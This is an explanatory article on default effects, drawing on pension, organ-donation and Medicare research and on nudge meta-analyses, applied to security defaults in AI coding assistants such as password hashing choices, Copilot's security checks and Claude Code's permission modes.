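# Default effects and secure-by-default settings in AI coding assistants

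## What a default is, and what counts as one in an AI coding assistant

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Economists have studied defaults closely in workplace pensions, where the default determines whether an employee who never fills in a form is enrolled. AI coding assistants, which write code for software developers, also have defaults, some of which affect security. One tool may scan the code it writes for flaws unless somebody turns the scan off. Another may choose a weak or a strong way to store passwords when the developer has asked only for a sign-up page. Software makers call a product "secure by default" when the safer option applies until somebody changes it. The pension research may be a poor guide to how much these defaults matter, because a developer who receives code is not in the same position as an employee who receives a pension. What counts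 as a default in a coding assistant must also be defined carefully.

### Defaults in a workplace pension

*The Effect of Default Options on Retirement Savings*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two ways of enrolling new employees in a pension plan. Under standard enrolment, employees join only if they opt in, while under automatic enrolment the employer signs them up and they can opt out. The plan and the employees' rights may be identical in both cases, in which case the only difference is what happens when an employee does nothing.

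An employer can also require an active choice, with no default. The employee must tick yes or no before going on, for example before the payroll office will finish the paperwork, and not answering selects neither option.

All of these are decisions about choice architecture, the way someone presents options to others, including their order, their wording and the default. The Pensions Policy Institute (2017), a British research body, describes automatic enrolment as a redesign of choice architecture that uses people's inertia. Automatic enrolment also requires the employer to set a contribution rate and an investment fund for any employee who chooses neither, so it involves several defaults, and an employee can override one and keep the rest.

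The default effect is the difference in how many people end up with an option when it is the default and when it is not. Suppose that 70 of every 100 employees belong to the plan under automatic enrolment and 40 of every 100 under opt-in. The default effect is then 30 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

A default leaves every option open. A law that required all employees to save, with no way to opt out, would be a mandate, and we could learn nothing about defaults by counting the savers. The default is not necessarily the popular option, or the one an expert would recommend. Security engineers, however, tend to use the word to imply a recommendation. Under the principle of "fail-safe defaults", which Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, traces to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, a system should refuse access unless some condition permits it.

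### How developers work with an assistant, and what accepting means

Coding assistants come in three forms: line completion, chat and agents. The developer accepts code by a different act in each.

In line completion, the assistant proposes the next few words or lines while the developer types. GitHub Copilot shows its proposal in grey text, and GitHub tells users to press Tab to accept it. Esc dismisses it, and other shortcuts show the next suggestion or open more in a separate pane. Copilot can also propose changes elsewhere in a file. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes pressing Tab once to move to the proposed change and again to accept it. In both cases, the code is on the screen when the developer accepts it.

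In chat, the developer describes the task in ordinary language and the assistant replies with a block of code, often with an explanation. The developer accepts the code by copying it into the project or pressing a button that inserts it, and can ask for changes first.

A coding agent plans a task, edits files, installs packages and runs programs by itself. How often it stops to ask for approval depends on its configuration. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several permission modes for its agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the developer approves a change before it is made. The acceptEdits mode writes changes to the developer's files immediately, and the developer reviews them afterwards, for instance with git diff, which lists every changed line. In auto mode, the agent works without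 routine prompts while a second AI model, the classifier, checks its actions.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that classifier aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the developer's environment. A new file that stores passwords insecurely appears to be none of these. The developer would have to read the file to notice the flaw at this stage, and auto mode does not require that.

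Accepted code is code from an assistant that the developer keeps in the project, edited or not. In line completion and chat, the developer has to act to keep code, so under a strict definition the default is no code. An agent that edits files freely leaves its code in the project unless the developer rejects it, so by the same definition the default is whatever the agent wrote. The comparison with pensions therefore fits agents better than it fits the older tools.

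### One sign-up page, three ways to store a password

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a page where new users register with a name and a password, and doesn't mention security. The site has to store something that lets it check the password when the user comes back, and it could store any of three things.

The program could store passwords as plain text. At login, it would compare what the user types with what the database holds. Anyone who steals the database could read every password.

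The program could store a hash of each password. A hash function turns text of any length into a fixed-length string that can't practically be reversed. At login, the program hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes can still hash likely passwords and look for matches, and a faster function lets the thief try more of them. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) explains that graphics processors compute MD5, an old and very common hash function, and the similar SHA-1 so quickly that neither is adequate for passwords in most cases. A draft standard from the IETF, which develops internet protocols, classes MD5 among "obsolete hashing mechanisms". Plain MD5 also gives users with the same password the same hash, so a thief can test each guess against every account at once.

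The third possibility is a slow, salted hash. A salt is a random value that the program generates for each password, adds before hashing and stores with the result. Identical passwords then produce different hashes, so the thief has to repeat every guess for every account. *A Future-Adaptable Password Scheme* (Provos and Mazières, 1999) introduced bcrypt, a hash function that also makes each guess slow and has a setting, called the cost, that the site can raise as computers get faster. At cost *c*, bcrypt runs 2^*c* rounds of its slowest step, so raising the cost by one doubles the work. Naiakshina and colleagues report that Spring Security, a widely used Java component, sets the cost to 10 (1,024 rounds) and that recent work commonly uses 12 (4,096 rounds).

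A thief with a million guesses and 10,000 stolen accounts needs a million computations to test every guess against every account if the passwords are hashed with unsalted MD5. With bcrypt, the same attack takes ten billion computations, each at least 1,024 rounds long at Spring's setting. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the current rules from the US standards institute NIST, requires a salt of at least 32 bits and a password hashing scheme with a cost factor, and recommends setting that factor as high as the service can handle.

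Newer functions such as Argon2 are stronger than bcrypt because they also require a lot of memory, which makes it harder to run many guesses in parallel. Naiakshina and colleagues score password storage on a seven-point scale, on which a good bcrypt solution gets six points and only such a memory-intensive function can get the seventh. They treat six as secure because it matches industry practice.

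All three versions of the sign-up page work. A developer who tests any of them can register an account and log in with the right password, and will be turned away with a wrong one. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore judge function and security separately. They count a solution as functional if a user can register and the data reach the database, and they use a seven-point score for security. The flaw in the plain-text and MD5 versions shows only when somebody steals the database. Security specialists call this a weakness, meaning a flaw in code that an attacker may be able to use. They usually classify weaknesses by number in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

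The same paper applies the vocabulary of defaults to web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites. Some frameworks give only "manual" support, so developers must assemble the salting and hashing from basic parts. Others are "opt-in", meaning they include a secure method that developers must think of or find. The paper reports a search for an "opt-out" framework, which would store passwords securely unless the developer prevented it. The search found none, and the paper suggests this is probably because it is very hard to stop a developer from saving any text unchanged. An AI assistant that hashed passwords with bcrypt without being asked would nearly provide this opt-out protection.

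### A setting, or the code itself

People use the word "default" for two different things in AI coding assistants. One is a setting that stays as the maker chose it until someone changes it. For example, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent by default checks the code it generates for security problems and tries to fix them before it finishes its work. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) lists the components, which include CodeQL (a program that analyses code for vulnerabilities), a database of known problems in outside packages, and a search for secrets such as access keys left in the code. The checks are free, but a project may have reason to disable one, for instance if CodeQL takes too long. In June 2026, GitHub extended the checks to other companies' agents working on its site (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

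GitHub's checks seem much like automatic enrolment in a pension plan, except that an employee can choose to leave the plan, while only a project administrator can turn the checks off. For developers without administrator rights, the checks are therefore closer to a mandate than a default.

Anthropic's auto mode is a closer match. It began as an opt-in feature, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic made it the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Developers can switch back with a key combination, and those who had pinned a different mode keep it. Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. The configuration value `default` still selects Manual mode, although most sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans no longer start in that mode.

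The other kind of default is the unprompted output, which is the code an assistant writes when the developer doesn't mention security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of professional engineers, uses "by default" in this sense, for what an assistant does "unless explicitly directed otherwise". If the assistant responds to the sign-up request with code that uses MD5, MD5 is the default in this sense, even though no menu lists it.

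The comparison with pensions is weaker here, because an employee under automatic enrolment knows they can stay in or opt out. A developer who receives the MD5 version sees one piece of working code, with no sign that a bcrypt version was possible. Copilot has shortcut keys for viewing other suggestions, but the developer has to ask for them, and the suggestions aren't sorted by security. Opting out therefore takes knowledge as well as effort, since the developer has to recognise the weakness and then write the alternative, or at least know enough to request it.

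Unprompted output is also less fixed than a setting. An assistant may answer the same request differently on different occasions, so its default for storing passwords is a proportion. Among sign-up requests that don't mention security, it is the share that produce code using a slow, salted hash. The model's training, the maker's instructions and the customer's configuration all affect that proportion. A developer can also change it by telling the assistant to meet security requirements. The developer can type this security instruction for a single task or put it in a project memory file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Such a file is a default in both senses, because somebody sets it once and it can then change what the agent writes even when a request doesn't mention security.

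### From the setting to the finished program

A changed setting protects users only if it affects the code that the assistant writes, the developer accepts, and the team merges and keeps. In the sign-up example, a company adds a security instruction to its memory file, and the agent uses bcrypt instead of MD5. The developer keeps the bcrypt version, or replaces it with something simpler because a package would not install. The team then merges the result into the main version of the program, where a later change may still undo it.

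Merging is usually a separate step. Developers bundle their changes into a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the main version, and colleagues may review it before it is merged. GitHub lets Copilot's agent write code and propose it in a pull request, but not merge it. When an agent delivers its work as a finished pull request, a developer may decide to keep the code and merge it in a single step.

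Suppose a change of setting raises the share of secure code in an assistant's unprompted output by a certain number of percentage points. The question is by how many points the share rises in the code that developers accept, and in the code that they merge and keep.

A little arithmetic shows what the answer depends on. Let *w* be the share of the assistant's output that is secure. Let *f* be the fraction of insecure output that developers fix before keeping it, and *b* the fraction of secure output that they break. If every request ends in some accepted code, the secure share of accepted code is

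*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*f*.

When the secure share of an assistant's code (*w*) rises, the secure share of the code developers accept rises by that amount times (1 − *b* − *f*), where *b* is the share of secure code that developers break and *f* is the share of insecure code that they fix. In a hypothetical example, developers fix 20 per cent of the insecure code and break 10 per cent of the secure code. If the secure share of the assistant's code rises by 30 points, from 40 to 70 per cent, the secure share of accepted code rises by 21 points, from 48 to 69 per cent.

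If developers changed nothing, every point would carry over to the accepted code. If they fixed every weakness and broke nothing, none would, because the accepted code would have been secure anyway. A small effect on accepted code can therefore mean either that developers fix weaknesses themselves or that they make secure suggestions insecure, and telling these apart requires measuring *f* and *b* separately. The formula also assumes that *f* and *b* stay the same when the default changes, but a developer who has come to expect secure code may read less of it and so miss the weakness when the assistant still writes MD5.

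## Why people keep a default

An employee who stays in a default pension plan and a developer who keeps an assistant's code may do so for different reasons. Economists and psychologists have proposed five: switching takes effort, people put it off, they take the default as advice, they already feel that it is theirs, or they don't notice that they have a choice. Several may apply at once. All five predict that many people will keep the default, so researchers have had to design experiments to tell them apart. Knowing the cause helps predict whether a default will work in a new setting. For example, a simpler form for leaving a pension plan will lead more employees to switch if effort is keeping them there, but it will change little if they take the default as advice. In that case, they might be more likely to switch if they trusted their employer less.

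### The effort of switching

In the simplest model, a person switches away from a default only if the gain outweighs the effort. That effort includes practical steps, such as finding a form or making a call, and the mental work of deciding which option is better. Under this model, people leave a default more often when switching is easy or when the default suits them badly.

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Every employee received a savings account linked to their salary. The researchers randomly set the default contribution at 5 per cent of salary for half of them and at zero for the rest. Anyone could change to a rate between zero and 10 per cent by visiting, phoning, emailing or texting the human resources department. The researchers also randomly assigned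 each employee a company match of zero, 25 or 50 per cent of what the employee saved over six months. The table shows the share of each group contributing after two months.

| Company's match | Default of zero | Default of 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25 per cent | 27% | 71% |
| 50 per cent | 57% | 86% |

Across all groups, 68 per cent contributed under the 5 per cent default and 28 per cent under the zero default, a default effect of 40 percentage points. As the model predicts, the gain from switching mattered. The effect shrank from 47 points without a match to 29 points with the largest match. But about four in ten employees with a 50 per cent match still saved nothing when zero was the default, and the effort of sending a text message can hardly explain that. A trial of electricity pricing, *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, also found a large default effect,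 although households could opt out by phone or online.

Mental effort is a better candidate explanation. Later in the Afghan experiment, human resources staff phoned a random group of employees and offered to calculate what they would save at different contribution rates. Of the 469 employees in this group, 54 changed their rate during the consultation, and 47 of those 54 had asked for help with the calculation. Employees chose whether to ask, so some may have intended to switch anyway. But the offer was made at random, and it raised the share who changed their rate by 9 percentage points. Most employees who were offered help still kept their existing rate.

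### Putting the decision off

The simple model doesn't explain why somebody who would gain every month from switching still hasn't done it after six months. Economists often explain this by present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight over everything later. They represent it by multiplying future costs and benefits by a number below one, usually written *β*. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models how people who procrastinate enrol in a pension plan, and examines when an employer should set a default at all.

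Suppose that switching away from a default costs 50, counting money and trouble together, and brings a gain of 10 a month. A person with present bias weights future costs by 0.7. If the person waits a month, they lose 10 and postpone the 50, which feels like 35 because it is in the future. Waiting therefore seems to cost 45, less than switching today, so the person waits. The comparison is the same a month later, and the person waits again. Without present bias, waiting would cost 60 and the person would switch at once. After a year of delay, the person has lost 120, more than twice the cost of switching.

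More generally, if *c* is the cost of switching and *g* the monthly gain, the person waits whenever *g* + *βc* is less than *c*, or

*g* < (1 − *β*)*c*.

In the example the right-hand side is 15, so any monthly gain below 15 leads to endless delay. If somebody reduced the cost of switching from 50 to 30, the threshold would fall to 9 and the person would switch immediately. Small costs can therefore keep people in a default that is very bad for them over time. (Blumenstock and colleagues use a version in which the gain also arrives later. The lost month then counts as 7, and waiting seems cheaper still, at 42.)

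The person delays because they wrongly expect to switch next month. If they realised that a month's wait would become a year's, they would compare 50 today with a year of lost gains, 87 even after the weighting, and would switch. Requiring an active choice has a similar effect because it removes the option of deciding later. Carroll and colleagues found that when a company made new employees choose, initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under opt-in. Three months after hiring, employees' savings looked as they would have after thirty months under opt-in. In the model, active choice is best when people tend strongly to procrastinate and want very different things, but automatic enrolment does better when they know little about finance.

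Blumenstock and colleagues tested for present bias by having the Afghan employees choose between real payments at different dates. Employees near the impatient end of the range were 9 percentage points more likely to stay at their default than those near the patient end, a modest difference. Present bias alone explained less than one per cent of the variation in who stayed. The researchers also offered some employees the consultation immediately and others a week later, expecting procrastinators to prefer the delay. Acceptance was 73 per cent for the immediate offer and 79 per cent for the later one, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

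The results at the end of the six months are more persuasive. The company withdrew the matching payments and required every employee to say whether they wanted to keep saving. Of the 161 employees who had started with no match and a default of zero, only one had opted in during the first two pay periods. Now 34 per cent of those who answered from that group chose to save. They had had half a year to think about it, but the original 1 per cent clearly underestimated how many would save when they had to decide. One employee with the 5 per cent default told the researchers that he had meant to change his rate in each of the six months but had never found time to work out how that would affect his budget.

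### The default as advice

Employees may keep a default because they assume their employer wouldn't enrol them in a bad plan. Economists call this endorsement. If endorsement causes the default effect, people should follow defaults from someone they trust and ignore defaults that are obviously arbitrary. But in Afghanistan, the company told employees that a lottery had set their defaults, and the default effect was still 40 percentage points. A default can therefore work even when it doesn't look like advice.

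A default can work as an endorsement. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, isolated this effect in a card game with 288 participants, most of them students. A decision maker had to say whether a set of nine cards held more red or black cards. Another player, the default setter, received a hint that was right 80 per cent of the time and then picked a colour as the default. The decision maker saw either two or five of the cards and could keep the default or opt out with an extra click.

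The researchers varied how the default setter earned money. In one version, setters earned it when the decision maker was right, so both players wanted the same thing. In another, setters earned it whenever the decision maker said red, whatever the cards were. In a third, the decision maker didn't know which of these two kinds of setter they faced. Decision makers kept the default 90 per cent of the time when interests matched, 74 per cent when they were uncertain about the setter, and 58 per cent when the setter only wanted red. Setters who only wanted red made it the default about 93 per cent of the time, so a decision maker who went only by the cards would have kept the default in roughly half the rounds. The extra click was the same in all three versions, so effort can't explain the differences.

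Altmann and colleagues may be too generous in treating decision makers as rational people who use the default as evidence. Their later article, *Communicating through Defaults* (2025), reports that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice, so something other than the information must have made the difference.

### The default as something already owned

People tend to value an object more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. A default might have a similar effect if people think of it as theirs and of switching as giving something up.

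Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, asked members of an online panel to imagine that a contractor had just finished work on their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. Some participants were told that the bulbs were incandescent and cost $9 in total, and others that they were energy-saving and cost $54. The contractor offered to exchange them for the other kind without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 participants, 44 per cent chose incandescent bulbs when those were already fitted, compared with 20 per cent when the energy-saving bulbs were. A second experiment with 126 participants gave almost the same result.

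Participants also listed their thoughts about the choice. Those whose default was incandescent bulbs tended to think of the advantages of incandescent bulbs earlier and to list more of them, and those whose default was energy-saving bulbs did the reverse. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people consider the reasons for each option in turn, starting with the default, and that recalling the first set of reasons makes the second harder to recall.

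The third experiment tested that explanation by controlling the order. When participants had to list the reasons for the default first, the default changed the share choosing each bulb by 39 percentage points. When they had to list the reasons for the alternative first, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the order of people's thoughts can produce or remove a default effect, although only 126 people took part and none of them received a real bulb. The experiments are less informative about the rival causes. Answers to questions about effort and advice mostly did not predict who kept the default, but the researchers asked people for their reasons after they had chosen, and people may not know their own reasons.

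In the Behavioral Scientist article *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, researchers who pooled earlier default studies reported larger effects when the design made the default look like advice or the status quo. The ease of keeping the default didn't predict a larger effect.

### Not noticing

People may keep a default even when they have not forgotten about it. In Afghanistan, Blumenstock and colleagues sent a random group of employees a text message giving their current contribution and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 changed their rate. These employees already knew what they were contributing, so the reminder had little effect.

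Inattention seems far more important in American drug insurance. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2021) studied people with low incomes in Medicare Part D, the public prescription drug programme mainly for older people. An algorithm picks a plan at random for each new member, who may choose another, but only 16 per cent did. Five years later, nearly two-thirds of those who began in their random plan had still not chosen a plan themselves.

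Brot-Goldberg and colleagues could test whether members stayed for a sensible reason, such as avoiding new paperwork or a different list of covered drugs, because the default sometimes changes. Each year, every plan submits a price. If the price is just below the government subsidy, members whom the programme had placed in that plan stay by default. If it is just above, the programme moves them by default to another plan, again chosen at random. Members on either side of the line are otherwise much alike. Almost none changed plans when the default was to stay, while 97 per cent did when the default was to move. Members who had been staying to avoid the trouble of a new plan, or because they felt the old one was theirs, should have acted to keep it, but hardly any did.

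The results also conflict with the simple switching-cost model. Members whose new plan was a poor match for their prescriptions cut their drug spending by 12.6 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for members with a better match. Yet the share who chose their own plan differed by only 2.3 percentage points between the best and worst matches, and was below 10 per cent in both groups. The pattern lasted at least two years, by which time many members must have learned at the pharmacy that a drug was no longer covered.

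Some people pay more attention than others. When a plan closed, 26 per cent of members who had originally chosen it made an active choice again, compared with 8 per cent of those who had entered it by default. But Brot-Goldberg and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the variation in attention came from temporary changes within the same person, so it would be hard to identify inattentive members in advance and help only them.

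Inattention can also be a response to the default. In *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin argue that making a high-quality option the default gives people a reason to stop looking and accept it "sight unseen". They confirmed the effect in an experiment that used decision time to measure attention.

### Experts, people in a hurry and sceptics

The table shows how the default effect should vary between people under each cause. These are deductions from the causes, and researchers have tested only some of them.

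| Cause | Expert | Person in a hurry | Person who distrusts whoever set the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Weaker, because deciding is easier | Stronger, because time is scarce | Little change, because switching is no easier |
| Putting it off | Weaker, because the cost is smaller | Stronger, because other tasks come first | Weaker, if switching seems more worthwhile |
| Advice | Weaker, because experts have their own information | Stronger, because there is no time to check | Absent or reversed |
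| Ownership | Weaker, if experts already know what they want | Stronger, because first thoughts decide | Weaker, if the default's faults come to mind first |
| Inattention | Little change, unless the expert looks | Stronger | Weaker, because there is a reason to look |

All five causes should make people in a hurry more likely to keep a default. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested this with small charitable donations. In their first experiment, 122 online workers had each earned an extra ten cents. Half would donate it unless they clicked on a smiley face, and half would donate it only if they clicked. Later experiments limited the time for such decisions, in some cases to two seconds. Across the experiments, they found that defaults clearly affected quick decisions and had little or no effect on slower ones. This was true even when participants didn't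 know their time was limited, so the cause was the shortage of time and not a feeling of pressure.

Dinner and colleagues had found no such difference in their second light-bulb experiment, where the faster half of participants took 23 seconds on average and the slower half took 64. White and colleagues reply that even 23 seconds is long enough to think. But their finding can't apply to every default, since the Afghan employees had six months and the Medicare members had years. How long people spend on the decision is probably what matters, and someone who puts it off or never notices it may spend no time on it.

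The card game gives the best evidence on expertise. Some decision makers happened to see cards that told them more than the default setter knew, and they almost always opted out when the default contradicted what they had seen. Less informed decision makers relied heavily on the default when the setter might share their interests, and generally earned more by doing so. But the well-informed decision makers had the evidence in front of them and had to decide in every round, whereas a security specialist who would reject MD5 on sight will see it only if she opens the file.

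Distrust weakened the default effect in the same game, but players with middling information still followed self-interested setters somewhat too often and lost money, even though they knew exactly what the setters stood to gain. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess at such motives. Altmann and colleagues found in a representative survey that consumers commonly believe companies and others set defaults strategically. Suspicion can even reverse the effect. White and colleagues cite a study by Brown and Krishna of default settings for products such as computers and holiday packages, in which sceptical buyers were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

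## How much opt-out rules change what people choose

Delay and inattention help explain why people keep a default, but an employer or software maker also needs to know how many people's choices it will change. The two best-known estimates come from a pension plan at an American company and an online experiment on organ donation. Researchers have since pooled dozens of similar comparisons but disagree about whether the pooled figures are too high.

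### A company that changed its enrolment rule

A 401(k) is an American workplace pension plan into which employees pay part of their salary. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2000; published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2001), Madrian and Shea studied the plan of a large health care and insurance company. Until the end of March 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From 1 April, the company enrolled all new employees unless they opted out. It set their contribution at 3 per cent of pay and put the money in a low-risk fund, but employees could change either at any time.

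Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after it, when members of each group had been with the company for 3 to 15 months. Participation in the plan was 37 per cent in the earlier group and 86 per cent in the later one, a default effect of 49 percentage points.

The company didn't assign employees to the two rules at random, so something else might explain part of the gap. On the day it switched rules, the company also dropped a one-year wait before new employees could join. Madrian and Shea checked whether the wait mattered by comparing two groups who both had to opt in, only one of which had faced the full wait. The wait made almost no difference to participation, which after 15 to 27 months was 48.7 per cent among those who had waited the full year and 49.4 per cent among the others.

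The default also affected how much people saved. Under automatic enrolment, 65 per cent of employees contributed exactly 3 per cent of pay, compared with about 4 per cent of employees in the earlier group. Most of the 65 per cent would otherwise have saved nothing. But even if every additional saver had contributed 3 per cent, and everyone else had chosen as before, only 53 per cent of employees would have contributed that much. The other 12 per cent of employees would probably have joined anyway and picked a different rate. The most popular rate under opt-in was 6 per cent, so the default probably led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

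Automatic enrolment raised participation most among the employees who were least likely to opt in. When employees had to opt in, participation ranged from 13 per cent in the pay group with the lowest rate to 68 per cent in the group with the highest. Under automatic enrolment, it ranged from 80 to 95 per cent.

Other companies had similar results. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, report that automatic enrolment at several large employers raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points six months after hiring. After three years the difference had narrowed to 31 to 34 points, because employees under opt-in kept joining. The size of a default effect therefore depends partly on when it is measured. Money seems to matter less than the default here, since participation fell by 8 points when one employer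 with automatic enrolment stopped matching employees' contributions.

### A group with no default

Comparing opt-in with opt-out can't show which rule is changing people's choices. Perhaps most employees want to save and opt-in keeps some of them from enrolling, or perhaps most don't care and stay enrolled under opt-out because it is the default. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a third group that has to choose without a default.

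In an online experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not organ donors unless they chose to be (opt-in), and others that residents were donors unless they chose not to be (opt-out). Both groups could confirm or change their status with a mouse click. A third group had no default and had to say whether they wanted to be donors. The share who agreed to donate was 42 per cent under opt-in, 82 per cent under opt-out and 79 per cent with no default.

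The donor rate was 40 points higher under opt-out than under opt-in, and 37 of those points lay between opt-in and the neutral group. Opt-out produced about the same rate as simply asking people, while opt-in kept many willing donors off the list. If the neutral rate had been 45 per cent, the same 40-point effect would have meant that opt-out was signing up many people who wouldn't have volunteered.

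The experiment was small, however, and its participants were making a hypothetical decision. If the three groups were about equal, each had about 54 members, and the 3-point difference between opt-out and neutral has a margin of error of about 15 points. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* reports that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, later speculated that a neutral question could achieve the same registration levels as opt-out. The paper reports no known large experiment on this question.

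The neutral result may also differ for other decisions. When the Afghan employees who had started with no match and a default of zero later had to choose, the share who wanted to save was between the earlier opt-in and opt-out figures. The comparison is rough, since those employees had months to think. It suggests that opt-in kept some people from saving and that opt-out kept others enrolled who would not have chosen to save.

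Johnson and Goldstein are better known for a chart of European countries. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, note that it often features prominently in teaching on the subject. In the opt-in countries, between 4 and 28 per cent of people had agreed to donate their organs, while in the opt-out countries the figure was between 86 and almost 100 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because the countries differ in other ways, and anyone who had never opted out counted as having agreed, even if they had never thought about it. The gap in registrations also doesn't mean that transplants differ as much.

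### The average of 58 comparisons

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched for every study that compared opt-in with opt-out and reported enough detail to calculate an effect. They found 58 usable datasets with a total of 73,675 participants. One dataset had 51 people and another had 41,952, more than half the total.

Some of these studies measured amounts, such as the size of a donation, and others measured the share of people who chose an option. To combine them, the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Cohen's *d*. For amounts, *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For example, if people give £10 on average under opt-in and £13.40 under opt-out, with a standard deviation of £5, then *d* is 3.40/5, or 0.68.

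For shares, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a formula known as the arcsine transformation. If a share *p* chooses the option under opt-in and a share *q* under opt-out, with angles in radians,

*d* = 2 arcsin √*q* − 2 arcsin √*p*.

The formula gives more weight to a change of a few percentage points near zero or 100 per cent, where such a change is harder to achieve. The same *d* therefore corresponds to a different number of percentage points depending on the starting share. A *d* of 0.68 would raise a share from 10 to 38 per cent, from 40 to 73 per cent, or from 80 to 98 per cent.

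The average effect across the 58 sets was 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. From a starting rate of 40 per cent, that interval corresponds to a final rate of between 66 and 79 per cent. A second calculation, which accounted for several results coming from the same article, gave 0.63. In the 38 sets with a yes-or-no outcome, the average difference between opt-in and opt-out was 27 percentage points. A summary from Columbia Business School describes this as people choosing the default "27 percent more often", which could be misread as a relative increase. From a starting rate of 40 per cent, a rise of 27 percentage points gives 67 per cent, while a relative increase of 27 per cent gives only 51 per cent.

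By the same formula, *d* was about 1.07 for the American pension plan and about 0.86 for the organ donation experiment. Both effects are larger than the average, so anyone who knows only these two famous examples will overestimate the effect of a typical default.

Jachimowicz and colleagues left out neutral groups, even when studies had them. Their average therefore measures the difference between opt-in and opt-out, but not how far either rule moves people from what they would choose if asked.

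### Defaults that did little or backfired

In 46 of the 58 results, the default increased the share of people who chose the option by a statistically significant amount. Ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant decrease.

Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated that 98 per cent of this variation (*I*²) remains after allowing for chance differences in who was in each sample. Nearly two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so the same team could get quite different effects from one experiment to the next.

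The researchers then looked for features that might predict the size of the effect. Defaults worked better when people were buying a product or service, and probably worse when the decision concerned the environment. The difference for consumer decisions was large (*d* = 0.73). The environmental result was close to the usual threshold for significance, and whether it was significant depended on the method. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold stronger views about the environment than about products.

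Several other features made no detectable difference, including whether the study was a field experiment, took place in the United States or presented the default online, and whether the choice had real financial consequences for the participant. The researchers also had two coders judge from descriptions of each study how much the default looked like advice or the status quo. After they accounted for all these features, *I*² was still 92 per cent.

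Later experiments in *Framing the Default* also found a "weak to non-existent" default effect, both when participants considered changing jobs and when they considered taking medication. The same default can affect some groups more than others. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) report that customers with lower socioeconomic status were more likely to stay with a default of expensive green electricity. Poorer households could then pay relatively more than richer ones, although they cause fewer emissions.

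### Studies that nobody published

An average of published studies will be too high if researchers and journals tend to discard disappointing results. This is called publication bias. One sign of it is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if only significant results are published, the published small studies will be those with unusually large effects.

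Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern among default studies and didn't find it. Using one method, they estimated that eight studies were missing, but these were studies with large effects, and filling them in raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They warn that these tests can mislead when results vary this much, so not finding the pattern is only modest reassurance.

The main argument about publication bias concerns nudges in general. A nudge is a change in how a choice is set up that steers people while leaving every option open, such as a reminder, a clearer label or a default. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 400 effects from over 200 studies. They reported an average *d* of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. The average for defaults was 0.62, close to the earlier figure. They found signs of publication bias,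 which they judged moderate, and said the true average across all nudges was probably lower than their estimate.

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied that the bias was severe. They averaged the estimates from a range of statistical models, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. Some models estimated how likely a disappointing result is to be published, and others estimated how effects change with a study's precision. The estimated average effect of all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

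Maier and colleagues grouped defaults with other "structure" nudges, such as changes to the range of options or their consequences, and didn't calculate a separate figure for defaults. Their correction reduced the group's average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, but the plausible range ran from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a real one. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. Their title is much more negative than this result. The strong evidence against an average effect was for nudges that provide information, for which the corrected estimate was zero.

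The table converts these estimates into shares, starting from 40 per cent.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Corrected for publication bias? | *d* | 40 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Jachimowicz and colleagues | No | 0.68 | 73% |
| Defaults | Mertens and colleagues | No | 0.62 | 70% |
| Structure nudges, including defaults | Maier and colleagues | No | 0.58 | 68% |
| Structure nudges, including defaults | Maier and colleagues | Yes | 0.12 | 46% |
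| All nudges | Maier and colleagues | No | 0.43 | 61% |
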